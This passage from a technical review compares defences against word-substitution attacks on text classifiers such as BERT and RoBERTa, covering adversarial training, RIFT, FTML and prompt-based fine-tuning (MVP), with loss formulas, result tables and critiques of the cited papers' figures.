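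Before each round of adversarial training, A2T attacks the current network until it has produced altered versions of 20% of the training texts. On IMDB, this lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 66.0% and slightly raised clean accuracy. On MR, the success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on Yelp it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

Formento and colleagues compared A2T and FreeLB++ directly, using the benchmark's limits on similarity, changed words and queries. They also introduced SemRoDe, which attacks 10% of the training texts once and then minimises

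L + λ · D(H, H′)

where L is the ordinary loss, H and H′ are the network's internal vectors for original and attacked texts, and D measures how far apart the two groups lie. The weight λ was 1. The next table gives BERT's accuracy before and after TextFooler on 500 texts.

| Defence | AG News | SST-2 | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 → 30.4 | 94.0 → 11.4 | 86.0 → 13.8 |
| TextFooler examples added to the training set | 95.4 → 51.6 | 94.0 → 18.4 | 85.6 → 11.8 |
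| TextFooler examples with their own loss term | 96.4 → 58.4 | 94.6 → 18.4 | 86.8 → 18.4 |
| A2T | 96.4 → 41.6 | 94.0 → 16.0 | 86.8 → 13.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.4 → 52.8 | 90.8 → 16.8 | 84.2 → 16.4 |
| SemRoDe, with TextFooler examples | 95.6 → 69.4 | 94.2 → 40.2 | 85.8 → 39.0 |

FreeLB++ again helped a lot on AG News, but on the two single-sentence datasets it added only 2.6 to 5.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 3.2 points. It also took almost 13 times as long to train on MR as plain BERT. Wang and Lin found a similarly small gain for FreeLB on SST-2, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.6%. But they used only five steps, so their search was much narrower than FreeLB++'s. A short review often depends on one or two words, which may make it harder to protect than a news item with many clues to its topic.

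SemRoDe's lead is large, but it trained on examples from the attack used in the test. Training on examples from BERT-Attack worked almost as well, with 68.0% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler. Training on examples from PWWS gave only 35.0%, and under PWWS that classifier scored 45.0%, less than plain BERT's 56.2%. A more thorough greedy search also cut SemRoDe's accuracy on MR from 38.6% to 27.4%. Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

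SemRoDe also froze the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers, so training left most of the pretrained network unchanged. Freezing alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since a version with a simpler distance measure kept just 8.0% on MR.

### How attack limits move the scores

Formento and colleagues also varied the number of substitutes that TextFooler could try for each word. The figures are accuracy under attack on MR.

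| Substitutes per word | Plain BERT | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 33.8 | 51.8 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 32.6 |

When the attack can try only one substitute per word, plain BERT looks robust and the defence appears useless, but with 50 substitutes the defence adds more than 25 points of accuracy under attack. Raising the similarity floor from about 0.83 to 0.96 also made plain BERT look more robust, increasing its accuracy from 14.0% to 62.2% and reducing SemRoDe's lead from 25 points to 8.

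Limits like these help explain why plain BERT kept 12.5% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler in Jin and colleagues' original test but 19.1% in the benchmark. Jin and colleagues set no cap on the share of words changed, and their attack changed 22% of the words in an average news item. A cap of 30% would have stopped some of the attacks that changed the most words.

Matching the limits isn't enough to make papers comparable, though. Formento and colleagues adopted the benchmark's limits and still measured 30.4% for plain BERT, 11 points more than Li and colleagues. The two papers' scores for FreeLB++ were almost the same, at 52.8% and 51.5%, so the defence appears to add 22 points in Formento and colleagues' paper and 32 in Li and colleagues'. The papers differ even more on InfoBERT. On AG News under TextFooler, Li and colleagues report 31.8%, while Formento and colleagues, who trained it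 with more and larger steps than its original settings, report 49.2%.

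## Adversarial fine-tuning and the forgetting of pretrained features

All the classifiers in that benchmark started from the same pretrained BERT, so it could not show how pretraining and adversarial training affect each other. Dong, Lin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network forget part of what it learned in pretraining, including features that would help it resist attacks. Their remedy, robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT), raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack to 77.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain adversarial training and 38.1% for normal fine-tuning.

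### Distance from the pretrained network

Any fine-tuning can make a network lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dong, Lin and colleagues give two reasons to expect more forgetting in adversarial fine-tuning. Attacked texts are unlike the text in the pretraining corpus, so the network has to change more to handle them. Adversarial fine-tuning also tends to need several times as many training steps as ordinary fine-tuning, and the parameters keep drifting during those steps.

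To test this, they measured how far BERT's parameters had moved from their pretrained values during training on IMDB. The distance kept growing as adversarial fine-tuning went on. It was also larger at the end of training when they put more weight on robustness, which β controls in the loss

−log p(y|x) + β · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x̂) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change between x and its altered version x̂. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original text and 60% on the altered text. With β = 10, the value used on IMDB, the loss is 0.11 + 10 × 0.23, or about 2.4. A classifier that gives the correct label 75% on both versions has a loss of 0.29. Training therefore favours the more consistent classifier, even though it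 gives the correct label a lower probability on the original text.

The altered texts come from ASCC, which Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. ASCC takes a weighted average of the vectors of a word's substitutes, which keeps the result within the region they span, and adjusts the weights by gradient steps to make the attack as strong as possible. A penalty pushes the weights towards a single real word. A CNN trained this way had 75.7% accuracy under PWWS on IMDB with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

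Distance from the pretrained parameters is weak evidence of forgetting, because parameters can move a long way without changing a network's outputs much. Dong, Lin and colleagues make this point, and they don't test which linguistic features BERT lost. They tried two older remedies that act directly on the parameters: a penalty on distance from the pretrained values, and Mixout, which resets each parameter to its pretrained value with a probability of 60% at every step. If distance were the main problem, both should have helped. But the penalty lowered accuracy under the genetic attack by 0.5 to 1.4 points for BERT and RoBERTa on both datasets, and Mixout never raised it by more than 0.6 points.

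### How RIFT keeps pretrained features

RIFT compares features instead of parameters. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder next to the one in training. Let T be the frozen encoder's feature vector for a text, S the vector from the encoder in training, and Y the label. The aim is to maximise

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that still carry information about the pretrained ones among texts with the same label.

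Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so RIFT minimises L_task + α · L_info. L_task is the adversarial loss above, averaged over the training texts, and α sets the weight on remembering. For a batch of N texts that share a label,

L_info = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp f(ŝᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(ŝᵢ, tⱼ) ] − log N

Here ŝᵢ is the trained encoder's vector for the attacked version of text i, and tᵢ is the frozen encoder's vector for the original. The function f scores how similar two vectors are after small trainable networks have transformed them.

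This contrastive term trains the encoder to match an attacked review's features to the frozen encoder's features for the same review, picked from those of N reviews. With 32 reviews, blind guessing gives an L_info of zero and perfect matching gives −log 32, or about −3.5. To match well, the trained encoder must preserve details that distinguish one positive review from another, which predicting the label does not require. The frozen encoder receives only original texts because attacked ones may differ from the text it was pretrained on.

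Conditioning on the label matters because a contrastive loss also spreads feature vectors apart. In a batch with mixed labels, it would spread all the reviews evenly over the same space, while the classifier needs positive and negative reviews in separate regions. Applying the loss to one label at a time spreads reviews out only within their own region. The conditioned version scored 0.7 to 2.2 points higher under attack than the unconditioned one. On SNLI, the unconditioned version was slightly worse than plain adversarial training in three of four comparisons.

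RIFT's gains may not come from retaining pretrained features, though. L_info also trains the encoder to produce features that change little under attack, since the features of the attacked text must match those of the original. A frozen network without pretraining might therefore also be a useful target. Dong, Lin and colleagues did not test one, so they cannot separate the benefit of the pretrained features from that of the extra robustness training.

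### BERT and RoBERTa before and after

The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks covered 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | BERT, no attack | BERT, genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, no attack | RoBERTa, genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Normal | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| IMDB | Adversarial | 74.6 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
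| IMDB | RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| SNLI | Normal | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| SNLI | RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

Plain adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 60 points, and RIFT added another 0.9 to 3.2 points. If RIFT repairs forgetting, then either forgetting reduces these classifiers' robustness only slightly or RIFT repairs only a small part of it.

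The table's clean accuracy for adversarially trained BERT on IMDB, 74.6%, looks wrong. It is lower than the 74.8% reported under attack, but an attack cannot raise accuracy on the same texts. Sampling differences could explain this only if the attack almost never succeeded. Dong, Lin and colleagues list 78.1% for the same method in their test of different values of α. With that figure, RIFT improves BERT's clean accuracy by 0.2 points instead of 3.7.

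On IMDB, RIFT made BERT almost immune to the genetic synonym-substitution attack, which lowered the model's accuracy by only about a point. But the model's accuracy on unattacked reviews was 14.8 points lower than with normal fine-tuning. RIFT therefore gives a developer higher overall accuracy than normal fine-tuning only if more than about 27% of the reviews are attacked.

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but better pretraining, so comparing them comes close to isolating its effect. After normal fine-tuning, RoBERTa was 3 to 4 points more accurate than BERT under the genetic attack on both SNLI and IMDB. Adversarial training widened that lead to 6.9 points on SNLI but left RoBERTa 4.5 points behind on IMDB. A classifier's robustness after normal fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness after adversarial training.

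The reversal on IMDB may be due to the training settings. Dong, Lin and colleagues used the same β for both networks, and RoBERTa ended up with higher clean accuracy than BERT but lost much more of it under attack. A larger β might have moved RoBERTa closer to BERT's balance between clean accuracy and robustness. They also changed RoBERTa's tokenizer to produce one token per word, whereas in pretraining it split rarer words into pieces. This mismatch could matter more for long reviews with varied vocabulary than for short SNLI sentences.

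### Small networks with robust training against BERT

A small network trained for robustness can withstand attacks far better than a normally fine-tuned BERT. With certified training, the CNN from Jia and colleagues had 75.0% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, almost twice BERT's 38.1%. An LSTM trained with ASCC did even better. The next table combines IMDB results from the three papers.

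| Classifier | Training | No attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| BERT | RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| CNN | Certified | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| LSTM | Certified | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| CNN | ASCC | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

All three teams' attacks used the same source of substitutes, population size, number of rounds and language-model filter. Each team attacked 1,000 random reviews, though the reviews may differ between papers. Jia and colleagues also deleted out-of-vocabulary words, while the ASCC and RIFT teams cut reviews to 300 tokens.

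These differences could matter if the gap were a few points, but they probably don't when it is 37 to 41 points. If anything, 38.1% is high for normally fine-tuned BERT, because Dong, Ji and colleagues measured only 16.4% under the genetic attack. BERT's advantage is in clean accuracy, where it beats every one of these small networks by more than 10 points.

On IMDB, the ASCC-trained LSTM was also more accurate than BERT trained with RIFT, by 4.2 points on unmodified reviews and 7.0 points under PWWS, though its lead under the genetic attack was too small to mean much. On SNLI, a bag-of-words model trained with ASCC had 76.3% accuracy under the genetic attack, close to BERT's 77.5% with RIFT but well below RoBERTa's 83.5%. A pretrained encoder can therefore make an adversarially trained model more robust, but BERT did not do so on IMDB.

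Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT with the same defences and attacked them with the same synonyms, so the models can be compared within one paper. They added two larger datasets: Yelp-5, where the classifier predicts one of five star ratings, and Yahoo! Answers. The figures are accuracies under the genetic attack.

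| Dataset (training texts) | Training | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (25,000) | Normal | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| IMDB | ASCC | 75.5 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| IMDB | FTML | 81.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| Yelp-5 (640,000) | Normal | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Yelp-5 | ASCC | 49.3 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Yelp-5 | FTML | 56.7 | 57.6 | 55.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers (1,400,000) | Normal | 7.2 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers | ASCC | 59.6 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
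| Yahoo! Answers | FTML | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

With normal training, BERT was at most 6.5 points more accurate under attack than the LSTM, and on Yelp-5 it was not meaningfully more accurate than either small network. Under the label-only attack from Maheshwary and colleagues, normally trained BERT was 8.2% accurate on IMDB, compared with 17.7% for the CNN.

With ASCC, BERT was about 10 points behind the small networks on IMDB, level with them on Yelp-5 and ahead on Yahoo! Answers. Pretraining usually helps most when labelled texts are scarce, so this pattern is surprising. Adversarial fine-tuning on a small dataset may make BERT overfit and lose useful features, but the pattern can't confirm this because the datasets also differ in text length and number of labels.

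(The figures that Bouri and Saoud give for older defences on the CNN and LSTM on IMDB are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. These tests allowed eight synonyms per word instead of four, which explains the lower scores for synonym encoding.)

### Robust word vectors without the loss of accuracy

FTML, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, shows that BERT can resist these attacks without losing 15 points of clean accuracy. With FTML, BERT scored 91.3% on unmodified IMDB reviews and 81.5% under the genetic attack. The method adds a loss for each word w that affects only the first layer, where the word vectors are:

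mean distance to synonyms − mean of min(distance to a random other word, m) + m

Minimising this loss pulls synonyms together and pushes other words away until they are a distance m apart. The layers above then get nearly the same input whichever synonym the attacker chooses.

Yang and colleagues also froze word vectors and trained the rest of BERT normally. Accuracy under the genetic attack was 12.6% with BERT's pretrained vectors and 80.4% with vectors from FTML. Preserving pretrained features therefore did little good, at least in the word-vector layer, because the pretrained vectors were not robust to begin with. Pretraining is also unnecessary for this kind of robustness, since the CNN with FTML matched BERT under attack on IMDB and was only 3.2 points less accurate on unmodified reviews.

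The method depends on knowing the attacker's synonyms, and the attacks in this test drew theirs from the same list as the method. It also needs one vector per word, so Yang and colleagues nearly doubled BERT's vocabulary, from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Expanding it to only 43,549 entries lowered accuracy under PWWS from 81.2% to 64.7%.

### Later work on forgetting

Experiments with images provide more direct evidence of forgetting, because they test a network on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with descriptions, on one image dataset. They then tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's parameters further than normal fine-tuning did. Average clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 47.0% after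 adversarial fine-tuning, and to 54.8% after normal fine-tuning.

Their remedy resembles RIFT. They added a loss term that keeps the network's predictions for attacked images close to those of a frozen copy of CLIP. This raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, but accuracy under attack only from 27.0% to 28.4%. A second term, which keeps the network's predictions for attacked images close to its predictions for the original images, raised accuracy under attack to 32.0%. On the dataset used for fine-tuning, the full method reached only 14.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 19.3% for plain adversarial fine-tuning. Preserving pretrained features mainly helped with other tasks, whereas Dong, Lin and colleagues tested RIFT only on the task used for fine-tuning.

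Prefix-tuning instead freezes the pretrained network and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the text. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) reports that adversarial training of this prefix improved both robustness and clean accuracy over standard prefix-tuning, though training took far longer. The improvement fits the forgetting account, since a frozen network cannot lose what it learned. But it could also come from reduced overfitting, since a prefix has far fewer parameters than the full network.

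Other methods restrict which parameters change. *ROSE* (2022) attributes classifiers' fragility to fine-tuning that learns shallow patterns instead of using pretrained linguistic knowledge, and proposes discarding parameter updates that look unreliable. *ROAST* (Kim, Mao and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of selective training with adversarial perturbations.

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on robustness may depend on the type of pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares models before and after further fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Robustness fell in all eight pairs with BERT's architecture, by 16.84% on average, but rose in both pairs based on ELECTRA. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect words that another network has replaced, which may help it resist substitution attacks, but two pairs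 are too few to establish that.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on its earlier data, which avoids the weakness of measuring parameter distance. It finds that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, but that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may lack the capacity to learn something new without overwriting what it has already learned. The same approach could show whether BERT forgets more than a larger encoder during adversarial fine-tuning, and whether preventing that forgetting makes BERT more robust.

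## One RoBERTa network with and without pretraining

Dong, Lin and colleagues designed RIFT to preserve pretrained features but did not train a network without them. Raman and colleagues made that comparison by training RoBERTa on the same labelled texts from both pretrained and random parameters. Under TextFooler, the pretrained network was 42.8% accurate on AG News, compared with 13.4% for the network without pretraining.

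### How much pretraining adds

Both networks have the same architecture, size and tokenizer, so this is the most direct test of pretraining so far. Raman and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts and averaged the results over three training runs. As in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler could try up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news item. For BoolQ's yes/no questions, it could change up to 10%. A second attack, TextBugger, tried only five substitutes per word.

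A classifier can have higher accuracy under attack simply because its clean accuracy was higher. The table therefore also gives the share of clean accuracy that each network kept under attack, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Starting parameters | No attack | TextFooler | Share kept | TextBugger | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Pretrained | 94.5 | 42.8 | 45% | 61.8 | 65% |
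| AG News | Random | 89.5 | 13.4 | 15% | 19.4 | 22% |
| BoolQ | Pretrained | 80.6 | 28.2 | 35% | 38.3 | 48% |
| BoolQ | Random | 67.0 | 14.8 | 22% | 17.5 | 26% |

On AG News, pretraining tripled the share of clean accuracy that the network kept under TextFooler. If pretraining had raised only clean accuracy and left that share at 15%, the pretrained network's accuracy under attack would have been 14.1%. Higher clean accuracy therefore explains less than one point of the 29.4-point gap in accuracy under attack between the two networks. On BoolQ, it explains about 3 of the 13.4 points.

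The BoolQ comparison is less reliable. An accuracy of 67.0% is not far above guessing between two answers, and a classifier that mostly repeats one answer is hard to attack. The accuracy under TextFooler of the network without pretraining also varied by about four points between runs.

Two choices in the experiment may exaggerate the effect of pretraining. Raman and colleagues trained every network with the same low learning rate for at most 20 passes through the data. That suits fine-tuning but may be too little training for a network that starts from random parameters. The network without pretraining presumably also started with random word vectors, whereas the LSTMs and CNNs in earlier experiments had GloVe vectors. Pretrained word vectors alone might account for some of RoBERTa's gain.

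Even with pretraining, TextFooler turned more than half of the network's correct answers wrong on both datasets.

### Fine-tuning by filling in a blank

Part of that remaining weakness comes from how developers usually fine-tune. RoBERTa learns to predict hidden words in pretraining, but standard fine-tuning discards the output layer that makes those predictions and replaces it with new layers that start from random values. Their input is a single vector of 768 numbers, taken from a marker at the start of the text. The new layers are a 768 × 768 matrix and a 768 × C matrix, where C is the number of classes, so a task with four classes adds about 593,000 random parameters.

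Raman and colleagues propose model-tuning via prompts (MVP), which keeps the word-predicting layer and treats classification as filling in a blank. They add a short template containing a blank to the text, choose a word to stand for each class, and compare the scores the network gives those words. Unlike a prompted classifier, an MVP network trains on the task's labelled examples, and all its parameters can change.

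The example below uses the news item "The striker scored twice in the final." The templates are the ones used for AG News, but the item and the scores are invented. The classes "business" and "technology" score lower and are left out. In the last two columns, a word-substitution attack has changed "striker" to "attacker".

| Template | "sports" | "politics" | "sports", attacked | "politics", attacked |
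|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blank) news | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| This topic is about (blank) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Category: (blank) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| The category of this news is (blank) | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

With the first template alone, the attack would have changed the answer to "politics". The average over the four templates still favours "sports". A class can also have several answer words, in which case the highest-scoring one counts:

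score of class c = (1/|T|) Σ over templates t of [ max over words a in A(c) of z_t(a) ]

Here T is the set of templates, A(c) is the set of answer words for class c, and z_t(a) is the network's score for word a in the blank of template t. Training takes about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning. With four templates, prediction takes about one and a half times as long.

### Results with and without adversarial training

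Raman and colleagues compared MVP with several defences on RoBERTa. Their own adversarial training is a simple form of embedding-space training that shifts the word vectors once along the loss gradient, without changing those of the template's words. FreeLB++, the best defence in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, takes ten such steps. InfoBERT adds a penalty that suppresses irrelevant detail in the network's features, and in this comparison it also used FreeLB++'s training. The table gives accuracy before and after the TextFooler attack.

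| Method | AG News | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.5 → 42.9 | 80.6 → 28.2 | 93.6 → 40.2 |
| Standard, with one-step adversarial training | 94.4 → 47.7 | 78.9 → 39.0 | 93.6 → 44.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 94.4 → 46.9 | 80.6 → 37.2 | 94.0 → 43.4 |
| InfoBERT | 94.5 → 48.0 | 81.5 → 38.0 | 94.0 → 43.6 |
| MVP | 94.3 → 51.5 | 82.0 → 42.9 | 93.9 → 46.9 |
| MVP, with one-step adversarial training | 94.4 → 62.7 | 81.1 → 52.2 | 93.8 → 53.8 |

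(Some figures differ by 0.1 between the tables that Raman and colleagues print.)

MVP raised accuracy under attack by 7 to 15 points without training on any altered texts. With only 5% of the training texts, it was about as robust as standard fine-tuning on all of them.

MVP can only bring out robustness that pretraining has already produced. Without pretraining, MVP with a single template had 12.2% accuracy under attack on AG News and 11.7% on BoolQ, no better than standard fine-tuning. With pretraining, the same version had 48.6% and 35.9%. Pretraining added 36.4 and 24.2 points with MVP, which has the network fill in a blank, but only 29.4 and 13.4 with standard fine-tuning, which adds new layers. By this measure, standard fine-tuning failed to use about 7 points of the robustness available from pretraining on AG News and 11 on BoolQ.

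Even with the better fine-tuning method, MVP, adversarial training added another 11.2 points to accuracy under attack on AG News, 9.3 on BoolQ and 6.9 on SST-2. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. On AG News, adversarial training helped MVP more than twice as much as it helped standard fine-tuning. Some of these gains could come from overconfident probabilities that disrupt TextFooler's search, a problem Raina and colleagues later identified, since Raman and colleagues do not report rescaling the scores.

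The claim that MVP alone beats adversarial training is weaker, because FreeLB++ did unusually badly in these experiments. On AG News it added 4.0 points to RoBERTa and 6.0 to BERT, compared with 32.4 for BERT in the original benchmark. In that benchmark, BERT with FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, more than the 46.3% that Raman and colleagues report for BERT with MVP. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9% for the older FreeLB, which is also higher than MVP's figure. Baselines differ between these papers too, so the gaps between their results don't isolate the effect of the defence. MVP's lead over standard fine-tuning doesn't depend on these cross-paper comparisons.

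### Random layers and the pretraining task

Raman and colleagues suggest that MVP helps mainly because it adds no new randomly initialized layers and keeps the network on the task it learned in pretraining.

The first idea comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied image networks under natural changes in the data, such as sketches in place of photographs. Their argument is easiest to see in a tiny network, here with invented numbers. Suppose the right output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which already equals the right output. A new layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at a random value, say 0.5. In every training example, x₂ is zero.

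Training v alone raises it to 1, which makes the network right for every input. If v and the feature train together in small steps, they stop changing when v·b₁ = 1, at about v = 0.83 and b₁ = 1.20. No training example involves x₂, so b₂ stays at 1 and the network computes x₁ + 0.83x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. A rare synonym may be like x₂ if pretraining has produced a useful vector for it but the fine-tuning texts hardly ever contain it.

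Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train only the new layer first, with the rest of the network frozen (linear probing), and then fine-tune the whole network. On ten datasets with changed images, this two-step training was on average 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues tested the two-step training against attacks, along with two other ways to reduce the number of random parameters.

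| RoBERTa classifier | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, two new layers | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 61.8 |
| One new layer, without the 768 × 768 matrix | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 |
| Word-predicting layer applied to the start marker | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 |
| Linear probing first, one new layer | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
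| Linear probing first, plus a random 768 × 768 matrix | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 |

Every change that removed random parameters helped, and putting the large random matrix back after linear probing removed about half of the gain. However, the table shows smaller gains than Raman and colleagues report in their text. They describe the classifiers in the second and third rows as about 8% more robust than the standard one, but the average gains in the table are 6.0 and 6.3 points. For the classifier that combines initial linear probing with the random matrix, they report "over 10%", while the table shows 3.5 points.

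MVP with one template also gained 6.3 points on average, no more than the variants that simply avoid the random matrix, so the pretraining task explains little of the gain. The other 4 points of MVP's advantage appeared when it averaged over four templates, and Raman and colleagues did not test the standard classifier with comparable averaging.

The wording of the templates hardly mattered. Single templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5% on BoolQ, and the meaningless template "Ruby emerald", followed by a blank, scored 36.8%. The choice of answer words also mattered little. MVP scored 42.1% with "jack" and "john" standing for the two answers, and 41.2% with two unused entries from RoBERTa's vocabulary.

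Raman and colleagues compare that 41.2% with 37.4% for the classifier with one new layer, which has about as many new parameters, and attribute the difference to the pretraining task. But the first figure appears to be an average over four templates and the second to come from a single reading of the text, and averaging alone could produce a gap of that size.

They also cite MVP's failure to help a network without pretraining. This result fits both explanations equally well, because such a network has no pretraining task to return to and no pretrained features for a random layer to distort.

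Starting with linear probing may also help partly because it enlarges the final layer's weights. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 text datasets and confirmed that probing first left its features closer to the pretrained ones. Probing also made the final layer's weights much larger. Their overall size grew from about 1 to between 25 and 31 on two small datasets. In Tomihari and Sato's analysis, doubling that size doubles the change in the features at each step but quadruples the resulting change in the scores, so the features need to change less for the same change in the scores.

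Large final weights can also push probabilities towards 0 and 1, so part of the gain from probing may come from making the scores less useful to TextFooler. On one dataset, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points with probing and 53 without, though the average gap was almost the same.

Preserving features from ordinary pretraining may not be enough to make an adversarially trained network robust. In image classification, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning only a few parameters of a normally pretrained network produced little or no robustness, even with adversarial training. Linear probing without later fine-tuning preserved robustness well when the pretraining had been adversarial.

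### BERT, GPT-2 and later tests

Raman and colleagues repeated the main comparison on BERT and GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts the next word, so every template has to go at the end of the text. They also tested RoBERTa on two more datasets: DBPedia, which has 14 topics, and MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The figures are accuracies under the TextFooler attack.

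| Network and dataset | Standard | Standard, adversarial | MVP | MVP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 37.5 | 44.3 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
| BERT, BoolQ | 21.8 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 27.6 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 20.2 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa, DBPedia | 43.8 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 41.5 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

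MVP beat standard fine-tuning in every row. Adversarial training added about 9 points to MVP's robustness on average, counting the three earlier RoBERTa results, but the gain ranged from 1.4 points for GPT-2 on BoolQ to 25.5 for RoBERTa on DBPedia. On AG News, GPT-2 was 8.2 points more robust with standard adversarial training than with MVP alone. On BoolQ, part of GPT-2's gain from MVP came from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 61.0% to 72.5%.

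The BERT results also test the random-layer explanation. BERT's standard classifier adds only one small new layer, without the 768 × 768 random matrix. If that matrix were the main problem, MVP should help BERT much less than RoBERTa. On BoolQ, BERT did gain less, 9.3 points compared with RoBERTa's 14.7, but the two networks' gains were almost the same on AG News and SST-2. Averaging over templates could explain this pattern, because it should help both networks.

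Normally fine-tuned BERT kept 38.3% accuracy under attack on SST-2 in the tests by Raman and colleagues, but only 6.6% in those by Wang and Lin. Raman and colleagues let the attack change at most 10% of the words, or two words in a 20-word sentence, and this cap probably explains much of BERT's apparent robustness on SST-2.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between pretrained and random parameters on RoBERTa. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest later test of prompt-based fine-tuning, and its results only partly agree with those of Raman and colleagues. Nookala and colleagues tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered by 14 attack methods and checked for validity by people. After fine-tuning with one prompt and 64 examples per class,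 ALBERT performed 36.9% worse on these texts than on unaltered ones, a slightly larger drop than the 35.3% after standard fine-tuning on the full training set. Combining models trained with different prompts reduced the drop to 27.2%, which again suggests that averaging over prompts matters more than filling in a blank.

The two experiments differ in important ways. Nookala and colleagues gave the prompted networks far fewer labelled examples and tested them on texts altered in advance, so no attack searched for the weaknesses of the network being tested. Their comparison of encoders still supports a role for pretraining. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have similar designs and sizes but different pretraining. With the same prompt and number of examples, BERT-large's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 89.8% to 29.9%, and RoBERTa-large's fell from 93.5% to 58.8%.

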